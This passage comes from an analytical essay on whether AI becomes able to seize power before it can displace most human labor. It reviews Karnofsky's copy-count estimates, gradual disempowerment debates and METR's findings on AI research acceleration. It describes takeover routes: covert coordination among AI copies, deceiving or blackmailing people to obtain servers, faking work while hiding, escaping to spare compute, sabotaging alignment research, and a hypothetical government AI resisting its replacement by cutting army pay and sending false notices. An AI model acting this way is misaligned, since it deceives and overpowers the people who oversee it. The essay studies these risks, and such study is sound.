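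A LessWrong reader added that paying researchers to automate narrow tasks one by one wastes money that could go toward building a hundred thousand artificial researchers, who would then automate the rest. The same reader thought the article underrated how much human limits slow research, such as the decades it takes to train a scientist and the few hours a day anyone can think hard. Barnett defended his claim about value in his replies there. He agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people at essentially everything, but argued that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and other labor outside research. This is a fair answer to readers who thought he was dismissing the value of curing disease, but it doesn't affect the argument about which comes first.

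The authors also have a commercial stake. Their company, Mechanize, sells AI labs simulated workplaces for training their models, and it hopes eventually to help automate all valuable work. It currently focuses on software engineering, which is consistent with the authors' view that programming is an early target for partial automation. But this focus also means that Mechanize's customers are paying to automate a large part of AI research.

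### Comparing a researcher with a bookkeeper

The table compares a researcher at an AI company with a bookkeeper at a small firm, to make the claim about which comes first easier to judge. "Long memory" means keeping track of a situation over weeks or months, and "trust" means that a mistake could do real damage before anyone noticed it. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Job | Task | Physical presence | Long memory | Trust |
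|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Read papers and earlier results | No | No | No |
| AI researcher | Write and debug code | No | No | No |
| AI researcher | Propose experiments | No | Yes | No |
| AI researcher | Watch over a long training run | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI researcher | Interpret results and decide what to drop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bookkeeper | Enter invoices and receipts | No | No | No |
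| Bookkeeper | Match payments to orders | No | No | No |
| Bookkeeper | Run payroll and pay suppliers | No | No | Yes |
| Bookkeeper | Resolve disputed or missing payments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bookkeeper | Handle cash, checks and paper mail | Yes | No | Yes |

Bookkeeping and AI research look about equally hard to automate. AI can do a good part of each job without much memory or trust, and the rest of each calls for much the same abilities. Bookkeeping has settled rules and known right answers, which makes it easier to automate, but an AI researcher's employer builds the AI and can redesign the whole workplace around it. Small firms each have their own odd suppliers and half-remembered arrangements, which the AI would have to work around. I don't expect a long gap between automating the two jobs, whichever comes first.

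 Medical science is a better example for Erdil and Barnett, because so much of it happens at a laboratory bench.

Physical work makes this case harder to defend. Most of the world's workers need their hands to do their jobs, while AI researchers do not, so AI could automate AI research well before it can displace most human labor, even if it automated bookkeeping earlier still. The claim that other work will be automated before AI research is therefore more plausible for office work than for paid work as a whole. It also concerns the *complete* automation of AI research, and AI might become able to seize power while people still do part of that research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a probability of just under 30% that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

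### What this order would mean for a takeover

If broad automation came first, an AI that tried to seize power would face rivals of nearly equal ability, and its opponents would have had time to find weaknesses in their own systems. Developers would have seen slightly weaker models misbehave and tested remedies. Astral Codex Ten notes a drawback: no single actor would control the outcome. Governments and companies would compete with one another and respond without a clear plan, as they usually do.

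People would also have more warning. Erdil and Barnett expect the effects of AI to be "diffuse and salient", spread across many industries and obvious to almost everyone. They predict waves of job losses over several years or even decades, and a profound shift in public opinion before AI brings explosive growth. Christiano wrote that the most powerful AI would arrive when "everyone is already freaking out".

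This kind of warning depends on employers replacing people, which they may be slow to do. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Willison, 2026) discusses an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who find that the data still don't show AI causing mass unemployment. They argue that even in software, which has few regulatory barriers, growing AI ability need not lead to mass layoffs. AI could then pass D-cap without the upheaval that was expected to serve as a warning. Yudkowsky doubts that alarm would help much anyway, pointing to Covid, when governments were plainly alarmed but regulators still moved slowly. Voters who have lost their jobs to AI may also care more about getting an income than about preventing a takeover.

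The length of the gap matters as well as the order. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. If takeover capability arrives with the superhuman systems, a year after D-cap, and employers need five years to adopt AI throughout the economy, then an AI that seized control less than four years after becoming able to would do so before it had replaced most workers.

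## The argument that automating most work already makes takeover possible

Erdil and Barnett expect years of visible job losses before AI brings explosive growth, which would give people time to react. According to the preemption argument, AI could already be dangerous when those years begin, because the abilities that would let it do most jobs would also let it take over. The argument runs as follows:

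1. Most paid work includes programming, computer security, research, management and persuasion, so AI at displacement capability can do all of these.
2. AI that can do these jobs can run in enormous numbers.
3. A population of such AIs, acting together, could overpower people.
4. Takeover capability therefore comes no later than displacement capability.

In this argument, AI with ordinary professional ability can take over because there is so much of it, and none of the premises involves superintelligence. Bostrom's AI, by contrast, takes over because it far exceeds the rest of civilization in the abilities that matter.

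### Karnofsky's population estimate

The best-known support for premises 2 and 3 is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky assumes that AIs coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason" and asks whether they would win, meaning that all people would be dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. He assumes that each AI can do roughly what a person can do remotely from a computer.

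His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system therefore already owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. Computing work is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by Cotra, assuming 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

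number of copies that could run for a year = 10^30 / (10^14 × 31.5 million) ≈ 300 million.

That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and Karnofsky put the number at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, and their number might soon reach billions. He compared them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

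### The estimate with current hardware

Karnofsky was imagining a system built around 2036 with a training run of 10^30 FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 2,000 times less. Under his formula, a run of that size would yield about 160,000 copies. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, they will reach 10^30 FLOP almost five years after Grok 4's.

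But AI companies now have large fleets of chips just for running models, so a single training run is a poor guide to how many copies they could run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's fleet could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough to match all of Grok 4's training every 50 days. It put the fleet's output at about 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day. A person thinks through the equivalent of roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output would match the work of 80 million people. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could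 already do.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole world. They projected how many AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of memory for them. Running today's best models nonstop, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, they could run 1.9 billion agents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

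The table converts these estimates into full-time workers. An AI that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people working 40 hours each.

| Hardware | AI it would run | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for a 10^30 FLOP training run | Human-level AI of about 2036 | 1.3 billion |
| Enough for the largest known training run | The same | 700,000 |
| OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | GPT-5 | 7 million |
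| 6% of a leading company's computing power in late 2027 | Superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed | 210 million |
| AI chips produced worldwide, 2025–2027 | The best models of 2026 | 140–700 million |
| The same | A cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 billion |

The results differ by a factor of more than 10,000, largely because they cover different hardware and models. The global estimate for today's best models is the closest to Karnofsky's figure, at between a ninth and about half of it. But his population belongs to a single developer, while many companies in several countries will own the chips that Li and Bye count.

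Capacity is also growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as the raw computing power of its chips. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate, its 7 million workers became about 32 million within a year. Premise 2 therefore looks sound unless AI that can do most jobs costs far more to run than today's models.

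It is less clear whether anyone could use so many AIs. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year. It also notes that a research result becomes a product only after prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, which take time however many researchers there are. Still, it finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and doesn't think it depends on such large numbers. If a few million AIs would be enough, some companies may already have the hardware to run them and lack only AIs that are capable enough.

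### Whether most jobs include the right ones

Employers pay people to program, do research, manage and persuade, which supports Premise 1. But AI that can do most paid work may still be unable to do some of it, and the missing part could be essential to a takeover. For example, suppose that a takeover needs five particular skills and that AI masters skills in random order. When AI has 80% of all skills, the chance that it has all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance is 77% when AI has 95% of skills, and only 0.24% when it has 30%.

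On these assumptions, Kokotajlo's suggestion that automating about 30% of human tasks might be enough for people to lose control looks very unlikely. Even with 20 independent routes to losing control, each needing five skills, the chance would be only about 5%.

His suggestion becomes much more plausible if the relevant skills arrive together. They may well, because a single general model can learn to program, write, plan and persuade, and AI companies put particular effort into programming and research. The same reasoning supports premise 1. Most of the world's workers do physical work, so AI can't reach displacement capability until it can do much of that too. Office skills seem likely to come earlier, though someone who expects physical work to be automated first would have little reason to accept this argument.

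AI might have all the right skills but be no better at them than an ordinary professional. A thousand average chess players can't beat a grandmaster by voting on each move, and a million average managers might not be able to plan the conquest of the world. Karnofsky replies that the AIs he describes would win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. He also expects many of them to match unusually well-paid scientists, engineers and traders. Their opponents would be ordinary professionals too, since few generals or ministers are brilliant strategists.

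Having many AIs helps more with work that divides easily, such as searching software for security holes or persuading people one at a time, than with a single decision, such as when to strike. Speed might help with such a decision, because a planner thinking 50 times as fast as a person can do almost a year's thinking in a week. A reader of Karnofsky's post added that AI wouldn't stay at human level for long, because nothing special happens at that level of intelligence. But that is a different argument, and it leaves open whether takeover becomes possible before or after AI can do most jobs.

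### Whether the AIs would act together

Companies could automate most jobs without using any AIs that share an aim. They might replace bookkeepers, drivers and warehouse workers with thousands of specialized systems from different suppliers. A program that only matches invoices to payments couldn't take part in a conspiracy. AI could therefore become able to displace most human labor while it was still far from being able to seize power suddenly.

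But the agents in Li and Bye's estimate are sessions of general models, such as those behind the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, so enormous numbers of them could be copies of just a few systems. In a comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a reader argued that copies of one AI could work together far more coherently than any corporation. A corporation is full of internal disorder and waits for a few executives to make key decisions, while the copies could pass on what they learn directly. However, copies of the same model can represent both sides in a lawsuit, each working for its own client. Copies share abilities and tendencies, but that doesn't guarantee that they pursue the same goal in every job.

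The AIs would also have to coordinate without people noticing. Karnofsky suggested that they could open email accounts and write to one another. A reader asked whether an overseer could then pose as an AI and ask about the plans. The reader expected companies to use AI to monitor their AI, and argued that any method AIs could use to establish trust in one another would also help people check on them, so it would be odd to assume that AIs can easily trust one another while people struggle to tell what AIs want. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take effective oversight for granted.

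The reader's objection works well against a conspiracy between unrelated systems, but copies of one model are harder to catch because each may be able to predict what the others will do without exchanging messages. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* expects human-level AIs to understand one another at least as well as people do. If the overseer is a copy of the model it is watching, it may join the plan.

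The preemption argument fails at premise 3 if AIs are unable to coordinate, but not if they could coordinate and are unwilling to, because they would then already be capable of takeover.

### AIs that defend people

Matthew Barnett objects that an AI trying to conquer the world would have to defeat other AIs as well as people. This is a serious problem for premise 3, because the progress that lets AI do most jobs would also give the defenders AI security staff as capable as the attackers.

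Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power is a reasonable objection to many stories about dangerous technology. But he thinks it fails if AIs as a group have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with those of humans. His reply is correct if nearly all the AIs join the takeover attempt, as he assumes.

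In a world with 100 million equally capable AIs, people would have no AI on their side if all of them joined a takeover attempt. If a tenth of them joined, 10 million attackers would face 90 million AI defenders, along with human armies and police, and people would still own nearly everything. The attackers could then win only if attack were much easier than defense, which it might be with some weapons. Karnofsky mentions biological weapons, and even a large number of loyal AIs might not be able to contain a pathogen after its release.

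The number of AIs that would join a takeover therefore matters a great deal, and the preemption argument gives no way to estimate it. A flaw in one widely used model could affect tens of millions of copies at once, and companies that train their models in similar ways might all introduce the same flaw. This would be less likely if several independent developers used different methods.

Competition could also force an AI to act early. One of Karnofsky's readers argued that if an AI waited quietly, people might build another AI that could defeat it. The first AI would therefore have to seize the world's powerful computers soon, and people would probably notice. Another reader thought the AI might need to stay quiet for only about ten weeks while it placed copies of itself elsewhere. The first reader doubted that it could gain an overwhelming advantage that quickly.

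Rivalry between countries makes a single dominant population of AIs less likely. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* calculates that a 10^30 FLOP training run would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of world output, and so expects governments to be heavily involved. It describes an American and a Chinese bloc, and the first to build human-level AI keeps its monopoly for six months to two years. The second bloc's AIs might oppose the first bloc's, which supports Barnett's objection. But a government hurrying to catch up might spend less effort on making its AI safe, and both blocs would probably use AI for military purposes.

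### Switching off the servers

People could try to stop a takeover by cutting the power to the computers that run the AIs. The hardware is concentrated enough to make this look possible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. One American data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's count. By the same method that produced the 7 million figure for OpenAI, it could run around 10 million AI workers, all of which would stop if its power failed.

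Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make a takeover harder, but he lists several ways around it. The AIs could persuade, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers and property for them, which humans would still officially own. They could break into a company's systems and make it look as though they were working hard while they pursued their own plans. Once they had a safe base, they could earn money, build weapons and recruit allies until governments hesitated to attack it. In the analysis of his scenario, the blocs' race for AI leads them to build protected research sites with their own power supplies, which the AIs could use as such a base.

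Karnofsky doesn't expect warning signs to solve the problem either. He compares the AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and then join in quickly when they see a real chance of success. There might be scattered incidents of AIs stealing or lying, but he doesn't think these would make the whole world stop using AI.

This part of his case fits an automated economy better than one that could be automated but hasn't been. In his main scenario, companies have already given AIs a large role throughout the economy and perhaps control of robots and military drones. Switching off the servers would then stop much of the world's production, so people would be reluctant to do it. At D-cap, people might still be doing most jobs themselves, so shutting AI down would disrupt much less. His main scenario therefore supports the claim that AI could take over by D-real more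 strongly than the preemption argument's claim that it could do so by D-cap.

In his second scenario, the world adopts AI slowly and keeps only a small number of human-level systems. The researcher Carl Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because so much computing power would be available to any AI that got loose. A single AI might break into a few servers, copy itself and recruit some people, then use their help to make money and rent more hardware. To outsiders, the operation could look like people running a financial trading business.

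This version doesn't need widespread adoption, but it needs an AI that is very good at escaping and hiding, which takes more skill than doing a job as well as an average worker. The AI also has to grow from a few copies to millions before anyone finds it, while other AIs may be looking for it. How easily people could shut the servers down also depends on whether machines could keep working without human help.

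### How much earlier takeover could become possible

Even if all its premises hold, the argument shows only that AI able to seize power suddenly arrives no later than AI able to displace most human labor. It could arrive on the same day or ten years earlier, and the longer this lead is, the longer an AI could wait and still seize power before displacement happens.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives a rough median estimate of three years between AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, with about an 80% chance that the step takes less than ten. If AI becomes capable of takeover between those two points, it would probably do so no more than a few years before it could do all cognitive work.

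Slow automation of physical work could lengthen T-cap's lead over D-cap. Suppose AI could do nearly all office work by 2030 but robots couldn't do most manual jobs until 2036. If a takeover needed only office skills and the help of some people, T-cap could come by 2030, at least six years before D-cap. If it needed robots able to replace people in factories, mines and power stations, T-cap might come no earlier than 2036. The preemption argument is consistent with both cases.

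## The case that gradual loss of control is a danger of its own

Kulveit and colleagues see gradual loss of control as a danger in itself, whereas the preemption argument treats it as something a sudden takeover might cut short. They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But they give more weight to the fact that none of these systems could run without human work and thought. Nobody has ever seen a modern state or economy that didn't need people, so it is easy to overlook how much this need protects them.

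### What happens when institutions stop needing people

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People spend what they earn, and companies make what people will pay for. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and much of the spending that guides what companies produce also disappears unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

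Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and its police can refuse to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state funded by AI companies to today's "rentier states", which live largely on revenue from oil and similar sources and can give their citizens less attention.

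A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that by his account rejected violence and sex. If AI systems come to write, spread and even consume much of the world's culture, an ideology could flourish while harming people, because it would no longer depend on them.

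Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their labor or taxes. In the paper's milder outcome, people stay rich and comfortable but have little say over anything important. In the worse one, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

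All of this requires AI that can eventually outcompete people in almost every role, including in government and the security forces. It does not require a sudden jump in ability, a secret plan or cooperation among AIs. Humans can lose control even if each system does what its operator asks, because competition pushes companies and countries to replace people. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals fears neighbors that don't. So the paper assumes that AI becomes able to displace most human labor and, by the end, has come close to doing so, but it does not assume a takeover attempt. If the preemption argument is right, though, the process could finish only if AI held off from a takeover until then.

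### An early start

The process can begin long before AI does most jobs. A student who expects AI to do all translation by the time she graduates has little reason to study it, and a company that expects the same has little reason to train translators. Fewer people can then do the work, which makes AI harder to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Rising wages may also be misleading. In a simplified model in Kulveit's paper, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it has automated the last ones. Workers would then lose bargaining power while some of them were still needed.

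Gradual loss of control still matters even if AI becomes able to take over early. Suppose people begin to lose influence in 2027, AI becomes able to take over in 2032 and tries to in 2036, and employers would otherwise have finished replacing workers in 2045. The attempt comes nine years before displacement would have been complete, but people have already been losing influence for nine years, which may affect whether it succeeds. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years, so the whole process could also be much shorter than in this example.

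Losing some influence early is not yet a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A minister who relies on AI for advice can still hire human advisers, at least for a while. The early start supports the claim that the gradual route matters, but it doesn't show that this route would make the loss permanent by itself.

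### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed critique. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

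Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest on their behalf. Even if AIs earned wages, anyone could make more copies of them, and competition would push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. People with money would then shape culture through what they chose to watch and read. Most citizens might lose their influence over the state, but the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they would be next to lose it. Davidson finds it hard to see why such a small group would fail to coordinate.

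Kulveit replied, in the discussion below the notes, that property and tax revenue are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Officials can also collect money in someone's name without giving that person control over it. The predecessors of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collected customs for medieval kings who could spend the money, but the king no longer controls what it collects. Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control a large state or company today. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution, and that institutions will align their AIs to themselves. On culture, he noted that people with hardly any money can influence what Elon Musk thinks through anonymous social media accounts.

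One reader objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power peacefully with those examples in mind. The reader thought the AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by bloodless surrender in others, which is closer to a sudden seizure of power. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's point about formal ownership.

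Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI like that. Davidson says that if AI were aligned even to this degree, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. He has the stronger argument on one point, that the paper says little about how the last powerful people would lose power. But if a few hundred people came to control everything, that would still be a gradual loss of control for everyone else. Davidson grants this, and adds that it could happen without a coup. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about extreme concentration of power, reports a complaint that observers may struggle to tell human power-seeking from AI power-seeking, since most takeovers would probably involve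 both.

### A second way for the process to end early

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is misaligned enough to neglect human interests but not enough to seek power. His other main objection is that this middle state would have to last for years, during which people would set millions of superintelligent AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person.

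He expects the middle state to shift in one of two directions. If the AIs are aligned well enough to make some progress on alignment, they help build better-aligned successors, which make further progress. If they are not, the work stalls. The AIs might be sabotaging it while pretending to be aligned, in which case they are already seeking power. Or they might not care about solving the problem. They would then have no reason to hide their indifference, so people would probably notice and try to fix it, which might produce either properly aligned AI or AI that seeks power.

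Davidson's argument therefore gives a second way the gradual route could end early. It depends on AI's goals and how long they stay the same, whereas the preemption argument depends on what AI is able to do. On his account, even if AI could displace most human labor years before it could seize power, the gradual loss of control could still stop partway, either because alignment improved or because AI began to seek power openly, and only the second would lead to a takeover.

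But his argument doesn't cover the early years. It depends on AIs that are better than people at alignment research, and until those exist, somewhat misaligned systems could spread through offices and ministries with nothing pushing them toward better or worse alignment. It also assumes that extra thinking will solve the problem, though Davidson himself suggests that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex, or that well-aligned AI might always cost more to use. The main worry in one of the replies is that if safer AI performs much worse, competition could stop people from adopting a solution they already have.

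Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and stop buying AI that tells them they are losing control. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that spend more than 99% of the value they produce on the systems' own aims and give their owners the rest. He found this scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on such a scale.

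### How a gradual handover could help a takeover

Gradual and sudden loss of control may be stages of one process. In an online discussion of the original paper, one of its co-authors wrote that gradual disempowerment interests them partly because they think it increases the risk of a takeover, much as a race between developers does, but admitted that the paper doesn't develop this link. Duvenaud similarly told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely future is a period of gradual disempowerment, followed by a coup or some other fast loss of power once AI runs much of the military and people have weaker ties to the state.

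In a hypothetical example, a country lets AI draft its decisions on taxes, benefits and policing, while 100,000 officials check them. The drafts are good, and a neighboring country has already saved a lot of money by dropping the checks. Over ten years the government dismisses 95,000 of the officials. Taxes on AI companies replace most of the income tax.

Suppose first that no AI ever disobeys. In the tenth year voters elect a party that promised to let people appeal to a human judge. The new minister asks the AI for a plan. It answers truthfully that appeals would take two years instead of a day, and that hardly anyone still understands the rules, which have grown too long for a person to read. The minister drops the idea. Services are excellent and elections are fair, but the elections change very little. If the AI answered to the prime minister personally, the result would be closer to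 what Davidson expects, with one person holding the power that 100,000 officials used to share.

Now suppose that the AI is misaligned, and that in the tenth year parliament votes to replace it. The copies in the treasury stop paying army units that support parliament. Those in the police system send officers to the wrong places, and other copies send every ministry a convincing notice that the vote was invalid. In the first year this would probably have failed, because officials could have telephoned one another, paid the soldiers by hand and refused strange orders. By the tenth year only 5,000 officials are left, and they get nearly all their information from the AI.

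The AI in the second version succeeds because the people who could have stopped it are gone. It need not be more intelligent than it was in the first year. Handing over the administration has made a takeover possible sooner, perhaps by years. Keeping some officials who can do the work without AI would therefore protect against both outcomes, although the government would pay for them every year and might never benefit.

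### Organized resistance

Jedlička faults gradual accounts for leaving out organized opposition, and thinks real people would resist more than the voters in this example do. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. He notes that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers were. He can imagine politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their independence to it. He expects the outcome to differ between the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ.

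Resistance could interrupt either route. Rules that kept people in important jobs would preserve some of the need for people that Kulveit's argument relies on. Jedlička also suggests that fear of superhuman AI could cause a "social singularity", an upheaval that comes before such AI exists and is large enough to redirect or stop its development. If the upheaval came early enough, no AI would become capable of a takeover.

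Timing matters because strikers need work to withhold. In the example, a walkout by 100,000 officials would paralyze the country, while a protest by 95,000 former officials would barely disturb it. Kulveit and his co-authors consider revolt but expect a state with advanced AI to be able to predict unrest and put it down. Jedlička's examples are not very encouraging either, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public is doing, and that a superintelligent system might be able to foresee social unrest or even set it off.

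## How far AI has automated coding and AI research

People need time to organize resistance, and how much they have depends on how quickly AI improves. The main reason to expect very fast improvement is the AI research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The loop affects the order of the two thresholds because so few people work in AI research. If AI took over their jobs first and the loop were strong, AI could become superhuman at strategy and weapons research while nearly all other workers still had their jobs. Takeover capability could then come well before displacement capability, although new weapons would still need factories and tests. If the loop were weak, AI would have more time to spread through other jobs before it became superhuman at anything dangerous. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, agrees with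 Kokotajlo that AI companies are trying to automate AI research first, and adds that they have little reason to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money.

### When the loop accelerates

Better software lets the same chips do more work. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the quality of its software is like doubling the number of researchers. Progress also gets harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The loop accelerates only if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the quality of the software. If *r* is the number of times quality doubles when total research doubles, then

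time for the next doubling of quality = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1).

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If *r* is one half, the next two take 24 and 48 months, so AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

Erdil and Barnett raise the main objection, which is that experiments need scarce computing power. If researchers and experiments matter equally, twice as many researchers with the same chips produce only about 1.4 times as much research. The loop then accelerates only if each doubling of research more than quadruples software quality, unless better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Erdil and Barnett make an even stricter assumption, which limits the speedup to about five times. Nobody knows which assumption is right. Anson Ho and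 Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI write that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to get better data.

### Code

AI now writes most new code at some leading companies. Google says AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the results, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have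 more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

It has become hard to measure the effect more directly. METR ran an experiment comparing how quickly developers worked with and without AI, but wrote in February 2026 that the results were no longer reliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too low. Surveys of how much AI helps people aren't much better. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

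### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then took another approach and examined whether a company's models were improving faster than before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

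METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

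The result depends on the method of analysis. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

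METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic might instead have simply built a much bigger model, producing a one-time jump that it couldn't repeat at the same rate. Todd noted that the company's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR accepted that causes other than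 AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the full version. She writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Readers therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR, which saw the evidence, wrote that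 much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than two times, for three reasons.

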